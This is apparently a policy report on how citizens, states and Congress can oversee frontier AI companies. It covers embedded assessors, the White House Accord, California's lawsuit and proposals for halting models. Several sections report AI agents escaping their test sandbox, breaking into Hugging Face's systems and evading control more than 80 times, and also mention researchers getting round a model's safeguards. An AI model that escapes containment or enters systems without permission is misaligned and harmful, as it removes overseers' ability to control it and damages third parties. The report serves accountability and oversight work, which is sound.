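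OpenAI has had considerable control over what its outside assessors publish. In the contract excerpts it published in 2025, assessors needed its written approval to publish, and the contract terms were confidential. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. After METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer, the company received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

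Finally, the group should ask what happens after a bad result. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Scheming research*, its list of past assessments. Anthropic released the model anyway, and no rule required it to wait. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee, which can halt a release, had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, welcomes this but points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted.

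### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump had adopted for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which he still headed. Google's signatory was its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and OpenAI's was its president, Greg Brockman. The two-page document sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

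1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. It also makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also checks whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

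Nobody can enforce the accord, because it is a voluntary promise with no legal duty or penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". Even with a penalty, it would be hard to enforce, since Business Standard notes that it names no common auditor and no testing method. A company could hire a friendly assessor for a week and say it had complied. Under the four layers, the auditor also reports its findings to the board, with no requirement to tell the public.

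The accord may still be useful. Rivals made the same promise on the same day, so none of them has to fear being the only one to let auditors in. The signatories also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In the meantime, a citizens' group could ask each company to copy its promises into its frontier AI framework. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so promises that are now only moral could become legally enforceable there.

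### OpenAI's four agreements

Seven weeks later, OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its first embedded assessors. Altman had promised more on 12 September, when he said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access".

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of AI models) as assessors. Apollo Research and Transluce set out their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. Thezvi's commentary, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the work by METR and Goodfire at length.

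| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
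| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour are | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, with their written reasoning; selected tests and safety documents | A report that OpenAI may redact, with no results on internal-only models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model and records from that run; METR sets priorities within the agreed limits | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
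| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its researchers work at OpenAI with their own analysis tools | Some findings as the work proceeds; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI chose all four. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI is covering its computing costs and providing devices and desks. OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee who takes part and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. It is less clear how independent Goodfire is. It reportedly declined to be bought by OpenAI for more than 5 billion dollars, which suggests that it values its independence, but thezvi thinks its assignment looks much like contract work. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff, so the work may make the models safer without telling the public much.

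The rules on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees are strict. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive discussion. That would deter employees who want to raise concerns privately. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from approved staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team dropped a test to meet a deadline. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can't publish what she said, though it can tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule has some justification, since one employee's remark may be wrong, but OpenAI decides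 whether to confirm it.

Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective objects that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. All three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October think it is retreating from Altman's promise, and Tomek Korbak called that promise "an awkward overpromise". Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on so much of what the assessors examine.

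Thezvi's more basic criticism is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The reports may therefore not show whether the company ran a test it had promised. Transluce may come closer to checking this in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to carry out a second assessment. It would last about eight weeks and cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

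OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list. AI companies also worry that an assessor who has worked inside one of them could take its secrets to a rival. This fear is reasonable, since METR and Apollo have both worked with Anthropic too. It is a reason to supervise devices and restrict later employment, but not to stop an assessor from learning whether the company ran a particular test.

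No law forced OpenAI to work with outside testers, and it has done so more than most of its rivals. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), partly because it worked with a range of outside testers. The new terms are also better than the summer's. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

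The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models will probably keep more from the public than any other rule, because the public has no other way to examine those models. The Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to stop a release, will see Transluce's unredacted findings. But the public won't be able to tell whether the committee ignored a warning.

The pilots have only begun, and one assessor, Apollo, may already be dissatisfied. In November, Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

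### Government institutes

Government institutes don't depend on AI companies for their budgets. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both tested OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits CAISI with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI's staff at first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but after further analysis they built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, using versions of the models with some protections removed. It met weekly with the company and sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

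OpenAI wrote those accounts and had successful repairs to describe, but they show what government staff can add. Government staff can draw on national security expertise that few nonprofits have, and a company may be more willing to show them dangerous material. But both institutes worked under voluntary agreements, so neither could insist on access that OpenAI refused.

Governments also have interests of their own. Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development because he wants the US to stay ahead of China, so a centre inside his administration may find it awkward to publish a report that supports a delay. In 2025 the US and UK governments both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. A nonprofit can keep asking the same question after an election, although its donors may have strong views too. Because government institutes and private assessors have different weaknesses,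 a finding that both reach is better evidence than two reports from assessors the company picked.

### What happens when the client pays

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must have their accounts audited every year, and they pay the auditors themselves. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron went bankrupt the following year. Congress then required a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor, barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and set up a board to inspect audit firms.

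After these reforms, companies still paid their own auditors, as they do in many other countries. In Germany, EY approved the accounts of the payments company Wirecard for years before 1.9 billion euros turned out to be missing in 2020.

The best evidence that it matters who pays an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there. For some factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement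 came from payment alone.

In a similar arrangement for AI, each frontier developer would pay into a fund, a public body would assign the assessors, and a second team would repeat a few of the tests. But there may not be enough qualified assessors to assign at random, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to.

Financial auditors also have more leverage than AI assessors. If an auditor refuses to approve a listed company's accounts, lenders and investors become alarmed, and the company may be removed from the stock exchange. But hardly anyone outside the field noticed when Apollo declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6.

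### Whether there is anything to audit yet

An auditor in Gujarat could put an instrument in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. There is no comparable measurement or limit for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Ajeya Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk of auditing (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face break-in, but wrote this piece in a personal capacity.

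Cotra argues that companies' claims about this risk are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. Companies publish scores on tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. An auditor who approved such a claim would be offering a personal judgement that others could not check. She thinks assessors should instead work like scientists, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong, looking for evidence in many ways and publishing as much of it as they can. The industry could then develop shared standards for auditors to enforce.

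She expects three benefits from publication. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which is difficult now because social and legal obstacles make it hard to share details privately with a competitor. Scientists outside the companies, who would be harmed by a disaster too but have less to gain from going faster, could join the argument about standards. Readers could also judge the assessors, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient one.

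Cotra's argument is strong for loss of control, but it applies less well to promises about conduct. An auditor doesn't need settled science to check whether a company ran a promised test before a release. Standards and audits can also develop together. US law began requiring audited accounts in the 1930s, when the accounting profession had written down few of its rules.

Publishing evidence is also risky, because the same details can help thieves and attackers. Even METR's Hugging Face report described its methods but left out its code and the instructions it gave its AI agents. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. But if a company decides what to redact, it may remove the evidence readers need to judge its safety.

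### Letting a neutral reviewer decide redactions

An opinion article in Financial Express proposes limiting companies' control over what outside assessors publish about them. The assessor would keep control of its technical conclusions. The company could correct errors, supply more evidence and point out details that would create a credible security risk. An independent reviewer with security expertise would then decide what to leave out of the public version, which would still include the conclusion, the reasons for each cut and a note of any serious disagreement. American judges do something similar in public records disputes when they read a document in private before deciding whether an agency may withhold it.

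Suppose an assessor finds that a model gives useful help with a dangerous virus. The company wants to remove three things from the assessor's report: the model's answers, the number of times it gave them, and the statement that the model failed the test. A reviewer would probably agree to remove the answers, because they could hurt people, but keep the other two. At present, a company can claim that all three are confidential.

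The proposal leaves open who would appoint and pay the reviewer. If the company did, the original problem would return. A government institute could do the job, though it might be too quick to accept a claim of national security. Whoever did it would have to judge both what a rival could learn from a fact and what a criminal could do with it.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, a principle described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a flaw that others could exploit, but it needs a deadline. Google's security researchers normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A similar limit in an assessor's contract would keep a company from delaying an embarrassing report by leaving the repair unfinished.

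## Investigating a company and ordering it to stop

If a company refuses to show an assessor a document, the assessor can only mention the refusal in its report. A state's attorney general, its chief law officer, can demand the document with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. Companies often object that a subpoena asks for too much, and the two sides then bargain. If they can't agree, the state can ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, and the judge can punish a company that still refuses. Officials can also question staff under oath, which makes lying a crime. They can ask a court to fine the company or make it change how it works.

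### How citizens can start an investigation

The simplest way to prompt an investigation is to complain. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta invited anyone who knew about OpenAI's security incidents, or similar ones, to contact his office. A useful complaint gives the date, the product and what happened, and quotes any promise the company seems to have broken. It also names a record that the office could demand but the group can't. For example, parents who have tested a chatbot with 200 messages could send in the transcripts and ask the office to obtain the company's own tests with teenagers. The office doesn't have to act on a complaint, and most offices receive far more than they can investigate.

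A letter from several organisations is harder to ignore, especially if it asks for something the official clearly has the authority to do. In a letter announced by the advocacy group Economic Security Project, a coalition asked Bonta to have the OpenAI nonprofit's assets valued independently and to check whether its governance protects it from conflicts of interest. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have special powers over nonprofits such as OpenAI's, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. The same letter about Anthropic would have achieved little, because no charity controls the company.

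Officials can also write their own letters before using their legal powers. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Such a letter takes little effort, and a poor answer helps justify a subpoena.

A group writing to officials should assume that the company may one day read the letter. When OpenAI subpoenaed its critics in 2025, it demanded that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the nonprofit Encode, hand over his communications with California legislators about SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Calvin called this intimidation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors.

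Citizens can sue a company themselves, but they have to prove more than the attorney general does. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (in Russian) reports that the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in November 2026 to halt further AI development. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a private citizen describes a suit in Hawaii that asks for a pause until OpenAI adopts certain safety measures. In California, private plaintiffs can sue over unfair competition only if they have lost money or property. To sue over a public nuisance, they must usually show a special injury that the rest of the public didn't suffer. The attorney general doesn't have to show either.

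### California's suit against OpenAI

In September 2026 Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and around 1 October he subpoenaed OpenAI. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the OpenAI business in San Francisco Superior Court. No court has ruled on any of the state's allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment after assuring the public that it had strict controls. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the break-in, that its agents had already got out. OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found,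 according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Attorney General Bonta called the break-in one of 80 known incidents. These are times OpenAI says it lost control of its agents, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, the subpoena produced little beyond one very important number. But the lawsuit gives the state a second way to get the records, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question the other's witnesses under oath. The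 documents and testimony could settle who discovered the break-in. OpenAI announced in July that its own security team had discovered it, but California alleges that the company now claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

The state makes two claims in its suit. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. The state argues that the possible harm to everyone who relies on the internet outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

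California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that such an order could require monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by two defendants, the penalty would be:

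80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI takes in that much in a little over five minutes. But the fines could be far higher if the court counted every misleading message to the public as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson after a judge counted misleading marketing materials for its pelvic mesh implants individually. Still, a court order would probably affect OpenAI more than the fines, because it could change how the company tests every later model.

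OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added, in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying such behaviour. He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta also reported break-ins by their models. Their incidents don't excuse OpenAI's, but they may help it argue that its precautions were normal for the industry.

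Neither claim is based on SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. SB 53 bans false statements only on certain subjects, while the Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements on any subject and treats a breach of another law as an unlawful practice. The state could therefore still use SB 53 indirectly if it proved that OpenAI had broken that law.

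With older laws, nobody has to define a frontier model or wait for a legislature. But these laws give a company little advance guidance on how to secure a test, and nuisance claims are unpredictable. Local governments in California began a nuisance case against paint companies over lead paint in 2000 and settled it for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. AI companies may replace their models many times during a case as long as the lead paint one, so a temporary order early in the case could matter more than the final judgment.

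The suit could also discourage voluntary disclosure, because California drew partly on OpenAI's own reports to make its case. A rival's lawyers may conclude that publishing less is safer. A legislature could counter this by reducing penalties for companies that report an incident promptly.

### What other states allege about ChatGPT

Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, among other things. The state is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Its Attorney General wants the court to hold Altman personally liable. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. They say ChatGPT harms children, gives adults dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI says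 it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

Citizens can contribute more evidence to these cases than to California's, because families have the conversations on their own phones. Nobody outside OpenAI has a record of what its agents did during an internal test unless the agents left traces elsewhere.

### What Congress can find out

Congress can hold hearings, demand documents and call executives to testify, but it can't fine a company or order it to stop without passing a law. Members of the minority party can ask questions, but they normally can't issue subpoenas. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and Senator Ed Markey has suggested that there will be many subpoenas. Lau and colleagues report that Tech Policy Press is tracking the investigations lawmakers have promised,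 including those into AI companies, data centres and the industry's ties to the White House. Senator Chuck Schumer has promised to investigate the Trump administration and Nvidia's leadership. Democrats have also signalled that they will look at how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

House Democrats haven't decided who will lead investigations of AI companies. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose the idea because it would take subjects away from their committees. A citizens' group may therefore have to approach several committees. A witness who defies a subpoena may also escape prosecution, because Congress usually has to ask the Justice Department to prosecute, and the department can refuse.

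Hearings are more useful when members ask questions with checkable answers. In September, Representative Ro Khanna asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for his estimate of the probability of doom. Representative Ted Lieu asked him to certify that he could turn off Anthropic's models and agents, now and in the future. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quotes both. Nobody could prove Amodei wrong whatever number he gave Khanna, but one agent that kept running after a shutdown order would show that a certification was false. A group can send committee staff questions like Lieu's, such as how many of the 80 incidents the safety committee of OpenAI's board heard about, and when.

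### Who can halt a model today

In the same month, Senator Chris Van Hollen said OpenAI should remove GPT-6 Astra from public use if it couldn't guarantee the model's safety. He could not order the company to do so, and no US law gives anyone a power designed for that purpose.

The Commerce Department came closest in June, when it used export controls against Anthropic after Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. On 12 June it required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic couldn't tell in real time which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June but reserved the right to bring them back, as Hindustan Times' *Why the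 US restricted & then restored Anthropic's most powerful AI models* reports.

The order shows how quickly a government can take a model off the market. But export controls are a poor tool for stopping dangerous research, because American staff could still have trained and used a model inside the company. LawAI called the order a de facto licensing regime and argued that Congress urgently needed to pass a proper law.

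*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the AI companies disagree about what such a law should allow. In its published policy framework, Anthropic supports a new agency that could block a release. Google prefers developers to certify their own models to a body funded by the industry and supervised by the government. OpenAI wants a stronger government testing centre but doesn't address whether the centre should be able to stop a release. Meta rejects review before release and argues that even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead.

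### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's later proposals

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal bill. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* sets out the main terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed an imminent danger of a catastrophe, defined much as it is in SB 53, as more than 50 people killed or severely injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Independent evaluators would have to report such a danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To halt the model, the department would have to persuade a judge at one federal court in Washington, and no other agency could order a halt.

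Wiblin adds that the department would have to show that no milder measure would work, and that the judge would give no special weight to its opinion. Each order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its case again to renew it. To keep a model switched off for a year, it would need nine orders in a row. If it had a 90% chance of winning each time, and one result did not affect the next, its chance of winning all nine would be:

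0.9⁹ ≈ 39%

A judge who granted one order would probably be more willing to grant the next, so the true chance would be higher. The requirement that the danger be imminent is a bigger problem. Wiblin points out that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year might not qualify.

*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post by thezvi, includes Calvin's objection that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer but not the harm of leaving the model running. The post also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thinks the draft is fairly reasonable but gives less power to shut down models than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

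Anthropic told AFP that its draft would let the federal government "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The draft would also override some state rules. Its list of what states would lose includes the power to halt a model in an imminent catastrophe, but the leaked text never connects that list to the clause that overrides state law.

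Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had already called in June for government power to block dangerous models. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went well beyond his company's draft, proposing a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and a pace of development tied to progress on safety. Under the last part, the government could block training or deployment when a model's abilities passed set thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026, in Greek). Officials would no longer need to show that a disaster was imminent. Amodei now also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. The November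 elections may partly explain this change, since a bill that overrides state law has become harder to pass.

| | Who decides | What officials must show | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, in force now | Commerce Department | a national security reason | foreign nationals' access |
| State lawsuit, possible now | state judge | a breach of law or a public nuisance | whatever practices the judge forbids |
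| Anthropic's draft | federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | an imminent catastrophe | training, release and internal use, for 45 days at a time |
| Amodei's November proposals | government | abilities past a threshold without matching safeguards | training and release |

Amodei's plan would depend heavily on who sets the thresholds and how they test for them. It would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted its own experimental 14-day wait, which doesn't apply to safety work, and has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

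Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 91 days. If its researchers had to wait 14 days before using each model, they could use the newest one for 77 of those 91 days. If they had to wait 90 days, they could use it for only one day before the next model replaced it, so they would nearly always work one model behind.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 84 days. Some legislators reject any such compromise. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei opposes a pause or ban because he thinks that authoritarian states might build such systems first,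 that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

### How a government could abuse the power

A president who can halt a model can also threaten to, and the threat alone might make a company change how its chatbot answers political questions or drop its objections to a military contract. The public might never hear about it. An official could also use a safety order to help a favoured company by keeping its rival's product off the market for a few months.

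Recent events make this fear reasonable. In March 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that normally applies to firms with links to foreign adversaries. This was reportedly the first time the government had publicly used it against an American company. The export controls followed three months later, and Anthropic said they rested on a misunderstanding. In November, Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive, and the board did so. A president willing to lobby a company's board over its chief executive might also use a power over AI models to reward and punish.

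In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the technology entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Officials may also be wrong. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) notes that OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over fears that now look exaggerated. A mistaken halt could delay a medical discovery or a tool that defends hospitals against hackers.

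But the government already has export controls and the Pentagon's label, and it would keep both if Congress passed no AI law. In June, the Commerce Department took two models offline without having to convince a judge first. A statute could make it harder for officials to invent a pretext by requiring written reasons, evidence, a quick hearing and an end date. Courts have also restrained the administration already, as when a federal judge put the Pentagon's label on hold after a panel of other judges had refused to suspend it.

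Anthropic's draft rightly requires a judge to approve each halt, but it also sets a very high threshold for ordering one. A law could keep the judge and still allow an order when a model fails a specified test, before a catastrophe is imminent. That would guard against abuse without making officials wait until it might be too late.

The draft also lets nobody but the Commerce Secretary ask the court to act, even if the Secretary holds back to avoid upsetting a friendly company. Wiblin would leave the power to halt models with states such as California for now, because he thinks it is especially dangerous for whoever controls the military and the intelligence agencies to control AI companies too. Alternatively, he would let state attorneys general apply to the same federal court. State officials can also abuse power, and one state could disrupt a service that people use across the country.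 Letting several officials apply but leaving the decision to a judge seems the better protection, because a hostile official could not halt a company's models alone, and other officials could still apply if one neglected to.

### Whether the power will still work later

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that such a power might not work if governments wait until the danger is clearer before creating it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but a few can run the finished model. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner can copy it, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. A government that wants control therefore has to act before or during training.

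The better training methods that weaken SB 53's computing threshold would also make dangerous training easier to hide. Estimates of how quickly they reduce the computing needed range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, it would need about 410 in five years at the low estimate. At the high estimate, it would need 28 in two years, and inspectors would have to watch many small computer rooms.

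Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and considers five almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a dangerous model. Others, such as AI companies' political influence, can be reversed. Since nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, Barnett wants governments to start tracking chips and to require companies to report what their models can do, though these steps would not halt anything by themselves.

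Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI. The lack of a clear warning sign is also a weak basis for policy on its own, because it could justify almost any precaution at any time. The argument is strongest for cheap measures that would be hard to introduce later, such as keeping records of where large numbers of chips go. It is weaker for tracking devices inside every chip, which would give governments a permanent way to see who is running large computations. A legislature could limit that risk by applying the rules only to the biggest data centres, though it would have to lower the size threshold as training became cheaper.

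## Organising votes, campaigns and consumer pressure

Officials can halt a dangerous model only if legislators give them the power and they are willing to use it. Both depend on what voters will support. Customers can put pressure on a company without any new law. A group that wants to organise voters or customers should first find out what people think, because campaigners spend much of their time with people who already agree with them.

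### What polls can tell a campaign

A pollster typically questions about 1,000 people who resemble the whole population, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points either way. American polls in 2026 found wide support for regulating AI or slowing it down. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites polls in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation, 63% a pause to allow time for safeguards, and 86% independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down.

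The wording of a question can shift the result by far more than 3 points. As Austin describes it, the question about a pause covered both AI development and data centre construction. Someone who objects only to a data centre being built nearby would have to give the same answer as someone who wants all AI training to stop. Support might also fall if the question mentioned a drawback, such as a delay to new medicines.

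The answers a poll offers also affect its result. The Annenberg poll found 49% opposed to new data centres nearby, while The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports 65% opposed in an August survey of 1,000 adults. But 30% of Annenberg's respondents were neutral, and 70% of those who took a side were opposed (49 ÷ 70).

Two universities polled Ohioans in the autumn of 2026. Ohio Northern University found that 55% opposed data centres in their communities (FOX 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026). Bowling Green State University found that 71% favoured a temporary ban (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Both can be right, since someone who would eventually accept a data centre may still want a pause first. A campaign that quotes only the 71% overstates how many people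 are firmly opposed.

Jain (2026), in *Four things I changed my mind on after a year of polling*, complains that interest groups dominate polling on political issues and often ask loaded questions and withhold results they dislike. Jain's magazine, The Argument, has experts from across the political spectrum review its questions, and it publishes everything it asks. A citizens' group that pays for a poll could make the results harder to dismiss by asking an opponent to check the wording first.

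Many people also answer questions about things they have barely heard of. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) found that only 25% of American adults had heard a lot about data centres early in the year. Opinions formed on so little information can change quickly once a campaign begins. Pew also tested a cheap substitute for polling, using an AI model to predict how people would answer. Its predictions for nearly 300 questions were wrong by an average of 12 percentage points. For the data centre question, it predicted 3% instead of 25%.

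### Citizens' assemblies and company consultations

A citizens' assembly tries to find out what people would think if they had time to study a subject. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* defines it as a group of citizens, randomly selected to match the population, who explore an issue and recommend policy. Members usually read balanced briefings, question experts who disagree with one another, talk in small moderated groups, and vote on recommendations.

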